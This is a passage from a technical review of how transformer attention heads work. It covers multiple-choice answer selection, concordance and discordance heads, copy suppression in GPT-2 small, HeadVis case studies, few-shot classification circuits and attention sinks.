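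Haiku and Chinchilla seem to get the answer from different places. Chinchilla's heads attend to the correct option's label, which comes before its text. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the corresponding heads in Haiku attend to the line break after an option. By then the model has processed the option and could have marked it as correct. The heads can copy "B" from there only if earlier heads have moved the letter to the end of the option, as Kamath and colleagues had hypothesized. Lieberum and colleagues had considered a similar mechanism for Chinchilla but rejected it because Chinchilla's heads attended to the labels.

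Anthropic also tested the mechanism on 129 questions with two options. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement that the user intended harm. The "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option in 93% of cases, but the heads often failed to attend to that option because a refusal feature in the query interacted negatively with features for harm in the keys. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. A researcher who looked only for features that draw attention to an option would have missed the refusal feature's effect.

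It is less clear how the model identifies 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" feature seems to depend on features at "1945" and on features in the question that represent the end of the war, but the autoencoder's errors obscure most of the inputs from other tokens.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that such features can't be the whole explanation. If the options come before the question, the causal mask prevents the model from seeing the question while it reads the options, so it can't mark any of them as correct at that point. Some models can still do the task. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct scored 98.6% on a set of easy science questions with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In this case and two other combinations of a Llama 3 model and a question set, nearly the same heads made the largest direct contributions in both orders,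 which suggests that the model uses a similar mechanism for both.

The argument from the causal mask is sound, but the evidence from the heads is weaker. As the post acknowledges, two mechanisms could use the same heads. A list of heads shows which ones write the answer, but not why they attend where they do. The heads might look for a "correct answer" feature when the question comes first and for something else when it comes last. QK attribution on both kinds of prompt would be a better test. The post also covers only Llama models. Some of their heads attend to the correct label, as in Chinchilla, and others attend to the line break after the correct option, as in Haiku.

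### Yes-or-no questions

When Haiku is asked a yes-or-no question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow, it answers "Yes", and if the prompt says red instead, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues saw no clear evidence that Haiku does this by working out that bananas are yellow and then comparing that with the colour in the prompt, although they had expected to find something like this.

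The researchers traced the "Yes" to a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" to a feature for statements that don't fit together. Both features received most of their input from the word "banana", and much of that input came from general features of nouns. The inputs differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

What differed was which heads carried the information. The researchers called the ones that carried it in the yellow case concordance heads and the others discordance heads. Both kinds attend from the colour to "banana", but their scores respond to the two colours in opposite ways:

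| Colour in the query, with "banana" in the key | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Score rises | Score falls |
| Red | Score falls | Score rises |

The QK circuit therefore does the comparison. If the colour fits, the concordance heads attend to "banana", and their OV circuits turn the information there into the feature for plausible properties. If it doesn't fit, the discordance heads attend and write the feature for a mismatch. Whether a head attends from "red" to "banana" thus already depends on whether the colour is wrong, though a researcher who saw that attention might think the head was looking up the fruit's colour.

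To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the yellow prompt and, only in the queries of these heads, reduced a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Amplifying even one head's output could reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that the model accepts the statement only if they all agree but rejects it if there is one clear mismatch.

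The same heads help check sums. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" if the 5 is a 6. The concordance heads attend more from "23" to the second number when it is 5, and the discordance heads do so when it is 6. The query contains a feature for sequences of numbers that go up in fives, which matches "5" but not "6". The model seems to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart and check whether the second number fits. The researchers again saw no clear sign that it first worked out the correct sum.

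Failing to find a calculation doesn't prove the model never does one, especially when the autoencoders miss part of each activation. But the intervention on the banana prompt is good evidence that the model uses the comparison in the attention scores. The researchers don't yet know what other kinds of statements these heads can check, or exactly what their OV circuits read at the word "banana".

### What QK attribution leaves out

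QK attribution explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the other scores in the row. In the invented example, raising the start marker's score from 3 to 5 would cut the weight on option B from 0.70 to 0.26 without changing option B's table. Researchers can make a table for every position, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the negative terms that matter, so they have to look through the tables by hand.

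The method also leaves out some effects of position. Many models use rotary positional encodings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text, so the attention score depends on information that isn't in either residual stream. In a story with several aunts and uncles, each name should attend to the title just before it, but the features alone might not distinguish that title from the others.

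An explanation of one attention score may not hold for other prompts. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Haiku that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions on individual examples were consistent with a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The head that selects multiple-choice answers also does related things in other kinds of text, which the next section covers.

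Outsiders can't easily check the results on Haiku because the model's weights aren't public. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers a related tool for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed the method, which adds interpretable attention to Anthropic's attribution graphs.

### Finding the dimensions without a dictionary

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid autoencoders altogether. They start with a property that they think a head might match, such as an item's category, and collect queries $q$ together with two kinds of key. Keys $k^+$ match the query in that property, while keys $k^-$ don't but are otherwise as similar as possible. They then calculate

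$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,{k^+}^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,{k^-}^\top\big]$$

Each average is a table of how the components of the queries and keys vary together. Subtracting one table from the other cancels anything that is the same in both cases and leaves the part due to the match. A standard decomposition of the difference gives pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. The number of pairs needed to capture nearly all of the difference is the number of dimensions the property takes up.

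Lee and colleagues first tried this on single attention heads that they had trained to find an item by two hidden properties. When a head had enough dimensions for both properties, the method recovered the correct number for each, and swapping the recovered parts of two items' keys moved all of the attention from one item to the other. Heads with too few dimensions represented the two properties in overlapping ones, and the method could not separate them.

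They then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Instruct that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as the fruits. In Llama, each of the five categories they tested took up one dimension. This may partly reflect the design, because all the queries for one category represent the same request, and if they are nearly identical, the matrix will have only one significant dimension. The intervention, which replaced the five category dimensions of one item's key with those of an item from another category, is more informative. It moved much of the attention, far more than changing five random dimensions did, but not all of it, so the heads must also use something else.

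The second task was to remember which object is in which box. Suppose a prompt says that a hat is in box O and jam is in box Z, and the question is where the jam is. A head could find box Z by looking for the second box, because the jam was the second object, or by looking for the box associated with jam. Both methods normally lead to the same box, just as the position and token signals in GPT-2 small normally agree, so the attention pattern can't show which one the head uses.

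Lee and colleagues separated order from identity by comparing different sets of keys. For order, they compared the box in the matching place with the other boxes, while shuffling the objects between prompts. For identity, they compared a prompt with a copy in which another object, such as a pen, replaced the jam. With nine objects and nine boxes, order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either the order or the identity part of the keys between the correct box and another box moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Changing random dimensions had almost no effect.

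Lee and colleagues used the same directions to divide up an attention score. They split the query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, and each part's product with the key is its share of the score. In one example, identity contributed more than order, though this could be because identity has more dimensions. The head also gave some wrong boxes a high score for order or for identity, mistakes that are easy to miss in the attention weights. Order and identity didn't explain the whole score, and the method can't identify what the remainder contains because researchers have to think of a property before they can test for it.

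## One head on all kinds of text

Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 of GPT-2 small a negative name mover because, in sentences about Mary and John, it attends to the name that should come next and lowers that name's logit. But the head runs on every text the model reads, and few texts look like those sentences. The role inferred from one task could be the head's only role, one of several unrelated roles, or a special case of a more general one. Researchers have to examine the head on other kinds of text to find out which.

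### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web pages that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They propose that the head mainly suppresses copying. For example, in the phrase "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love" again because it is already in the text. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

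To see how often this happens, the researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the largest effect. These predictions account for about half of the head's total benefit to the model's loss. A prediction counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- Just before the head acted, the model was already predicting a token from earlier in the text. The researchers checked this with the logit lens, which passes an intermediate residual stream through the unembedding, and required the token to be among the ten most likely.
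- The token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- The token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

Eighty percent of the sampled predictions met all three. One of these came from a sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords. The model was inclined to repeat "Adobe" where the text has "passwords".

The result on names now looks like a special case. By layer 10, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have already raised the logit of "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that logit. This hurts the prediction only because the right answer in this task is a copied word. On ordinary text the copied word is often wrong, and the head reduces the model's loss overall.

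Copy suppression also explains why head 10.7 stops suppressing the right answer, "Mary", when researchers disable the name movers. The head suppresses a word only when something is promoting it, and nothing is promoting "Mary" any more. McDougall and colleagues calculate that the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, account for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when a name mover has copied it, so they attend more when the name movers are gone. But they don't seem to detect the prediction of "Mary". The researchers removed the direction for "Mary" from the name movers' output only where that output enters the later heads' queries, and most backup heads contributed about as much as before. Something else in the output must control them, and the researchers didn't identify it.

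### How much of head 10.7 this explains

A sample of the head's largest effects could be unrepresentative, so McDougall and colleagues also examined the weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most.

For the QK circuit, the researchers used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a model that is about to predict that token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the key with the highest score belonged to the same token. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token instead of the predicted one, which suggests that the head doesn't simply match identical tokens, as a duplicate-token head does. Such a head could have also produced the first result, because GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to represent tokens in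 its input and to predict them.

They then measured how much of the head's behaviour on OpenWebText fits the description, using an ablation that removes everything else. The ablation has two parts. The output part takes what the head writes from each source token and keeps only the component that lowers that token's own logit. The attention part keeps what the head writes from the 5% of source tokens that the model is predicting most strongly at that point, and replaces the rest with averages.

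Let $\bar D_{\text{kept}}$ be the average change in the model's predictions under this ablation, and $\bar D_{\text{removed}}$ the average change when the head's whole direct effect on the logits is replaced by its mean. Both are KL divergences, which are zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{removed}}}$$

| Restriction on the head | Share of its effect explained |
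|---|---|
| It can only lower the logit of the token it attends to | 81.1% |
| It can only use tokens the model is already predicting | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The share rises to 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where removing the head matters most. Researchers have described few heads in trained language models this completely. Most heads in GPT-2 small seem to do several tasks, but one rule covers most of what head 10.7 does.

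The 95.2% is less impressive than it looks because the ablation uses the head's real attention weights on the tokens it keeps. It confirms which tokens matter but doesn't predict how strongly the head will attend to them. A stricter ablation, in which the query contained only the directions for predicted tokens, recovered less. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses a copy, or by how much.

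Researchers also don't know why copy-suppression heads develop. Head 10.7 makes the model's predictions less confident, whereas most heads make them more confident. This fits Wang and colleagues' guess that such heads hedge, but the lower confidence could be a side effect of correcting earlier heads that copy too readily. Dropout during training can't be the whole reason, because the Pythia models were trained without dropout and still show a weaker form of copy suppression.

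Copy suppression is another general behaviour that has been confused with a specific task. Some heads seem to help a model state a known fact when the prompt contradicts it. Campregher et al., in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, found that these heads suppress copying in general, and that strengthening them can also suppress correct facts. The paper also found that the heads behave differently on different subjects, especially in larger models, so "copy suppression" may not fully describe them either.

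### Rhymes, years and relevant content

McDougall and colleagues could state what their head does in one sentence and test it. For many heads, researchers have no such hypothesis to start from, and Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to help them find one. The tool shows a head's attention patterns on many texts, starting with those where it attends most strongly. It also uses QK attribution to list the pairs of features behind any attention score, and it can do the same for what the head writes. Luger and colleagues used it on four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

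#### A head that matches rhymes

One of the heads attended from the second occurrence of "I'm" to the token after the first one, as an ordinary induction head would. But in one poem, its strongest attention was from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before.

QK attribution suggested that the head was matching sounds. The largest term paired a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. On the output side, the head turned a feature for a line break into a feature for predicting one. So the head copies the line break exactly after only an approximate match in sound. It predicts that the line will end after "gleam" because an earlier line ended after a rhyming word.

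Other heads matched words across languages, paired opposites, or paired items in the same position in two lists. A score for literal repetition would miss much of this behaviour. The account of the rhyming head rests on attributions, though, and Luger and colleagues don't report changing the sound features to see whether the attention moves.

#### A head that joins the pieces of years and words

Anthropic had already studied another head for its role in line breaks. This head attends from one line break to the previous one and helps the model calculate line width, using character counts from heads one layer earlier. On other texts, Luger and colleagues saw it also connect the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

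Different tokens can produce similar activations inside a head, so the head's behaviour on years, word pieces and line breaks might still have been the same. Luger and colleagues checked with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where its output was largest, and plotted each set along the first few of these directions. Years, word pieces and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three plots.

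The description was incomplete even for a head this easy to interpret, because neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown the cutoff at 1986. Luger and colleagues don't explain the cutoff.

#### A head that selects answers, and more

The next head copies the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions, and its attention patterns on those texts were hard to interpret. In the PCA plots, its activations formed one continuous cloud.

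The feature pairs were more informative. In a multiple-choice question, the head matched a query feature indicating that the model was about to answer with a key feature marking the correct option. It matched different but similarly related features in code that classifies the sentiment of a text and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key side marked some content as relevant, the query side indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind, and the head copied what was stored at the marked position.

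This could be one behaviour or a collection of similar ones, because each kind of text uses its own features. To find out, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and searched for other features that the matrix maps to nearly the same direction. They found features that mark relevant content in other kinds of text. These features are almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the key matrix brings them together. When the researchers ran the same search in the line-width head, starting from a feature for years, the nearest features were all about years.

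Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has a single general behaviour, finding the thing the model is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and couldn't state the behaviour precisely enough to test it on the rest.

### The item that doesn't belong

The fourth head attends mostly between places, people and teams. In a text about Jason Kidd, who is best known for playing for the Nets, the head attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets". This doesn't fit well with the obvious guess that the head connects things that go together, such as a basketball team and one of its players.

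Luger and colleagues then wrote their own sentences. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe. For a larger test, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

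The head doesn't need a way to recognise the odd one out. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, and subtracted the averages to leave only what was specific to each. They compared the results using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites:

| Vectors compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
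| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other countries' cities' keys | +0.01 |

The head's weights turn a positive relation into a negative one, which lowers the scores of a country's own cities but not those of foreign ones. The softmax then gives more of the attention to the foreign cities. For example, if four of the country's cities each score −2, a foreign city scores 0, and nothing else in the sentence matters, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention and each of the others about 9%. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

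#### Why the word "a" attracted attention

The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. Some of the texts that activated the head weren't about places, and in others it attended between places that all belonged to the same region. In one case, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" on the word "a" in a remark about having had a real laugh, and nothing about the word "a" could explain this.

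In the QK attribution, the largest contribution came from a feature for Ivory Coast in the query and a feature for Zambia in the key. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country mentioned. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they replaced it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, the attention fell to 0.10.

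The replacements also included the other 51 African countries, which received a median attention of 0.27. That is well above the figures for Zambia and Lusaka, as the hypothesis predicts, but less than a third of the original attention. So a mismatch with Zambia can't be the only reason "Ivory" attended so strongly to that word.

Luger and colleagues then looked for the source of the Zambia feature. The only earlier word connected with the country was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit organisation. A head earlier in the model attended from "a" to that name and wrote features for Zambia into the residual stream at "a". The later head read them there through its keys.

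The label "a" therefore did not show what information the position held. The same was true of the comma in the docstring model, though the comma's information at least came from a neighbouring token. A researcher who grouped the head's targets by word would have put this case under "articles" and might have concluded that the head does something unrelated to places.

Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does with places. In the sentences they wrote, the country attended to a city that didn't fit, while in the Zambia text the country itself didn't fit. Both cases involve attention across a mismatch, so a broader rule may cover them, but the researchers can't yet say what it is.

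### One behaviour or several

PCA neatly separated the line-width head's three behaviours, but Luger and colleagues use it only to suggest hypotheses. It shows the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the directions that affect attention. Two clusters could differ in a way that has no effect on the attention scores, so the head's behaviour would be the same for both. Two different behaviours could also appear as a single cluster if they separate only in dimensions that aren't plotted.

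The texts that activate a head most strongly don't show what keeps it from activating. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to replace such examples with explicit rules. They trained an autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and described each feature by the pairs of tokens that activate it, such as "If" followed later by "then".

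Some features also needed what Friedman and colleagues call absence rules. For example, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" might promote "English" unless the city is Montreal. Someone who read only the texts that activate this feature would see Toronto and Vancouver and have no reason to suspect an exception. The 1986 cutoff in the line-width head was easy to miss for a similar reason. Friedman and colleagues found absence rules for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer. They could describe most features fairly well with around 100 token pairs each, but features in later layers needed more pairs, and the descriptions still fit them less well.

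A more direct test of whether the line-width head has three separate behaviours would be to look for weights for three new heads, each with one behaviour, that together reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues propose this test but haven't carried it out. McDougall and colleagues' ablation is a similar test for a single behaviour, since it keeps only what fits the hypothesis and measures what is lost. Both tests require an exact statement of the behaviour, which the answer selection head lacks.

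Researchers have no general reason to expect each head to have only one behaviour. Each neuron in an MLP writes along a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write along as many directions as its internal vectors have dimensions. It could use some of those directions to join the pieces of a year and others to measure line width, and later components could distinguish the two without help from any other head.

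A head that can copy any token produces a different output for each one, and no single direction captures all of those outputs. Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs give each feature one direction, so they tend to split copying into many features. A long list of features for one head is therefore weak evidence that the head performs many different functions.

### Computations spread across heads

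A single behaviour could also be split across several heads. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues suspected that this happens but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for such cases in a small transformer with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, which can span several heads, instead of studying the heads themselves. They trained the pieces so that the model needs only about 205 of the nearly 10,000 at any given token. Any combination of the others should be removable, even one that a search algorithm has picked to do as much damage as possible.

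A piece of the query matrix reads one direction of the residual stream and writes into the queries of all six heads in its layer, by different amounts. Pieces of the key matrix work in the same way. For head $h$, the attention score is then proportional to a sum over pairs of a query piece $c$ and a key piece $c'$:

$$\sum_{c,\,c'} \big(v_c^\top x_i\big)\,\big(u_c^{(h)\top} R_{i-j}\, u_{c'}^{(h)}\big)\,\big(v_{c'}^\top x_j\big)$$

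Here $v$ is the direction a piece reads, $u^{(h)}$ is what it writes in head $h$, and $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation this model uses to encode the distance between two positions. Only the middle factor depends on the head, so one pair of pieces can change the attention patterns of six heads together.

#### Attending to the previous token

Head 1.1 in this model is a previous-token head by the usual test. But it puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also put substantial attention there. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this attention to one query piece and one key piece, both active at nearly every token. The two pieces interact most strongly at short distances, both in head 1.1 and in other heads.

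When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect. They also deleted only the term for this pair from the attention scores on individual prompts, and attention to recent tokens again disappeared across heads. This is good evidence that the heads share one computation that determines where they attend.

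The heads seem to use that attention differently. Their OV circuits read largely different parts of the residual stream, with no more overlap than expected by chance. The layer may therefore use several heads to move more information about the previous token than one head could, though Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak.

Head 1.1 takes part in at least one other behaviour, which it also shares with other heads. The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. As a result, head 1.4 attends to such tokens far back in the text, heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend to them a few tokens back, and head 1.1 makes them attend more to themselves.

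Some behaviours are more concentrated. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and pairs with key pieces for "it" and "there", which lets the model detect phrases like "there is". It acts mainly in head 1.3, to a lesser extent in head 1.5, and hardly at all elsewhere. (The detector is crude. A verb late in a text sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.)

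#### What remains uncertain

Bushnaq and colleagues found no piece located in a single head, which is unsurprising because the pieces span all six heads unless training confines them to fewer. The removal experiments are better evidence, but they depend on a decomposition that is only approximately right. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces found one whose removal changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. A 320-step search found one whose removal changed them by 40.2, so some of these pieces were more necessary than the method had judged.

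These results also don't quite give Luger and colleagues the example they wanted, a behaviour that is hard to see in any single head and becomes clear only when researchers look at several together. Attention to the previous token is plainly visible in head 1.1 alone. Bushnaq and colleagues make a related distinction by using the term "attention head superposition" only for layers that carry out more computations than they have heads. A layer can spread its computations over several heads without doing this.

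Ablation results are hard to interpret for researchers who start from attention patterns. Suppose they ablate head 1.1 to find out whether a model uses information about the previous token. They also remove some of the head's attention to punctuation, which may have nothing to do with their question, while other heads still supply information about the previous token. A large effect could therefore come from the lost attention to punctuation, and a small one wouldn't show that the model can do without information about the previous token. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is easier to interpret because one rule covers about three quarters of its direct effect, but researchers learned this only by testing the head on ordinary text.

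## Few-shot classification: reading labels from earlier examples

Bushnaq and colleagues found several heads sharing one computation in a small transformer. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe a task that larger models seem to spread over dozens of heads, most of which hardly matter individually. The task is few-shot classification. Each line of the prompt has a sentence, an arrow and a label, and the last label is missing:

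```
The bread was stale and the tea was cold -> bar
We danced until the band went home -> foo
The lift broke down twice in one day -> bar
Her letter made me smile all morning -> foo
Nobody answered the phone for an hour ->
```

The answer is "bar", the label for complaints. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to infer their meanings from the examples. An ordinary induction head at the last arrow wouldn't be enough, because it would match every earlier arrow, and the tokens after those arrows include both labels.

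The destination position is the last arrow, and the main source positions are the earlier label tokens. In a recent preprint, Stanford researchers Gao and Gao studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B before any instruction tuning. They have released their code, but no other group seems to have published a replication or a criticism yet.

They measure the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. For single-token labels, this equals the logit difference. A margin of 1 nat means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the correct label.

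### The proposed lookup

According to Gao and Gao, the model builds a table inside the prompt and looks up the new sentence in it. The main steps in Qwen3-4B are:

| Heads | Layers | Proposed contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 16 duplicate-token heads | 1–9 | attend from each label to earlier copies of it and record that it has repeated |
| About 20 writer heads | 10–23 | attend from each label to the sentence before it and write that sentence's class at the label |
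| Pooling heads | 20–23 | attend evenly from the last arrow to the labels and bring back whether any label has repeated |
| Query heads 22.10 and 23.26 | 22–23 | write the class of the new sentence at the last arrow |
| About 90 reader heads | mostly 21–29 | attend from the last arrow to labels whose class matches, and copy them |
| 24 brake heads | 22–34 | lower the logit of the most recent label |
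| Copier heads | 30–35 | turn what the readers copied into logits |

In the example, writer heads would record "complaint" at both "bar" tokens and "compliment" at both "foo" tokens. At the last arrow, the query heads write that the new sentence is a complaint. The reader heads then attend most to the two "bar" tokens and copy "bar". The reader heads resemble induction heads, but they match on the class of a sentence instead of on a particular token.

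Researchers had already described parts of this process. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* divides it into three operations, starting with the model encoding each sentence, and describes label tokens as where task information collects. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) gives a related two-step account of Gemma-2 2B, in which the first step matters more for some tasks than others. Gao and Gao add a claim about what each label token stores and how later heads use that information.

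### Separating keys from values

If the account is right, the keys at the label tokens should contain the class of the sentence, and the values should contain the label that the attention heads copy.

An attention pattern can't separate these, because it shows only that the reader attends to "bar". Gao and Gao therefore made two kinds of paired prompt. In one, they exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout and left the sentences alone. In the other, they kept the labels and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, so that a label that had followed a compliment now followed a complaint. They then copied either the keys or the values at the label tokens from the changed prompt into the original run. The table gives the results for the eight readers in Qwen3-4B with the sharpest attention:

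| Change to the prompt | Full effect on the margin | Effect through the readers' values | Effect through the readers' keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| Replace a sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

To test whether the keys carry the class or other details of the sentence, the researchers used a third kind of pair, in which they replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. The margin changed by only 0.08 nats, and no patch from the new prompt moved it by more than 0.06. The label tokens may store other details of their sentences, but only the class seems to affect the answer.

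Patching both keys and values at the label tokens in every layer exactly reproduces the effect of exchanging the labels. Gao and Gao prove that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at those positions. Patching only the values in layers 21 to 29 is more informative. It produced 86% of the effect, while patching random sets of the same size moved the margin by at most 0.03 nats.

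For the replaced sentence, patching the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 produced −2.35 nats of the full −2.87. The paper's text describes this as a patch of the keys alone, but its results table lists keys and values together, so the eight readers are clearer evidence for the split between keys and values. The figures for the other two models also mostly come from patching both together. In Llama, they show that the class matters at the label tokens in layers 7 to 20, but not that it acts through the keys. Replacing a sentence also has a much smaller full effect in Llama, −0.23 nats.

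The evidence for individual writer heads is weak. The top 20 together account for 64 to 92% of the effect, but none accounts for more than 5%, and ablating six of them did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers. Gao and Gao have stronger evidence about what these heads write. For each task, they found a single direction in the residual stream that separates the two classes at the label tokens. They then tried classes that the model can't learn from examples, such as whether a word has an odd or even number of letters. Adding the class direction by hand at both the label tokens and the last arrow raised accuracy from 50% to 71%, while adding it at only one of these places had almost no effect. So the later heads can use class information that the model would not have produced itself.

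Patching query heads 22.10 and 23.26 from a prompt whose new sentence belonged to the other class produced 40% of the change in the answer, while patching random pairs of heads from the same layers produced less than 4%. But what these heads write is almost unrelated to the class direction at the label tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. The readers' QK circuits apparently connect these two different representations to make the match. Looking for similar content in the residual streams at the arrow and the labels would have missed this connection.

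### Attention sinks

When an attention head that reads labels has no matching label to attend to, it often attends to the first token of the prompt. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that nearly 80% of all attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to this token, the start marker, on a typical prompt. Xiao and colleagues named this pattern an "attention sink" in their work on long texts, but other researchers had already called it "null attention" or a "no-op" in 2019.

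The softmax is the main reason for this pattern, since it doesn't let a head attend to nothing. But a head can put its attention on a position where it reads a vector close to zero, and then it writes almost nothing. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) expresses this as a gate. If the value at position 0 is negligible, the head's output at the last position $n$ is approximately

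$$h_n \approx (1 - A_{n0}) \sum_{j=1}^{n} \tilde{A}_{nj}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $\tilde{A}_{nj}$ are the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. With a weight of 0.91 on the first token, the head writes at only 9% of the strength it would have if all its attention went to the others in the same proportions.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. Of the vectors the head reads, the start marker's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest.

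Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that some tasks require a sink. In the simplest case, a single attention layer must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The layer needs the value vectors of ordinary tokens at the trigger, so they can't all be zero. To output zero at the other positions, it must put nearly all its attention on the first token, which has no content. With several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink in at least one layer, at some position. If the attention weights don't have to sum to 1, as in ReLU attention, the layer can do the task without a sink, and in Ran-Milo's experiments the sinks disappeared.

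Changes to the softmax in language models have similar effects. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites a version that adds 1 to the denominator, which lets a head's weights sum to less than 1. This version reduced the attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%. But in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), each head had an extra learned score to absorb unneeded attention, and some heads still used the first token.

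Sinks may also have the broader function of keeping deep models from mixing information between tokens too much, as Barbero and colleagues argue. In Gemma 7B, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the representations of other tokens much more when the researchers removed the start marker. This is compatible with the idea of an inactive head, since a head that writes nothing doesn't move information between tokens.

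### When a sink doesn't mean an inactive head

Strong attention to the first token suggests that a head is inactive but doesn't prove it. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models, including Llama-3.2-3B. They set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and tested the models on exam-style questions. On average, they could remove more than 12% of heads on each input and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. In most models, the best method was to compare the size of a head's output with that of the other heads in its layer. Checking for attention to the first token missed some inactive heads, because a head can attend to other tokens and still output almost nothing.

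A head can have an effect even when it attends to a sink. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied image models and found two kinds of sink with the same attention pattern. At some sinks, the value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. At others, it has a normal length, so the head adds the same vector to many positions. In Llama-8B, *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the value vectors at sinks tend to point against those of ordinary tokens, so attention to a sink could cancel part of what a head reads elsewhere.

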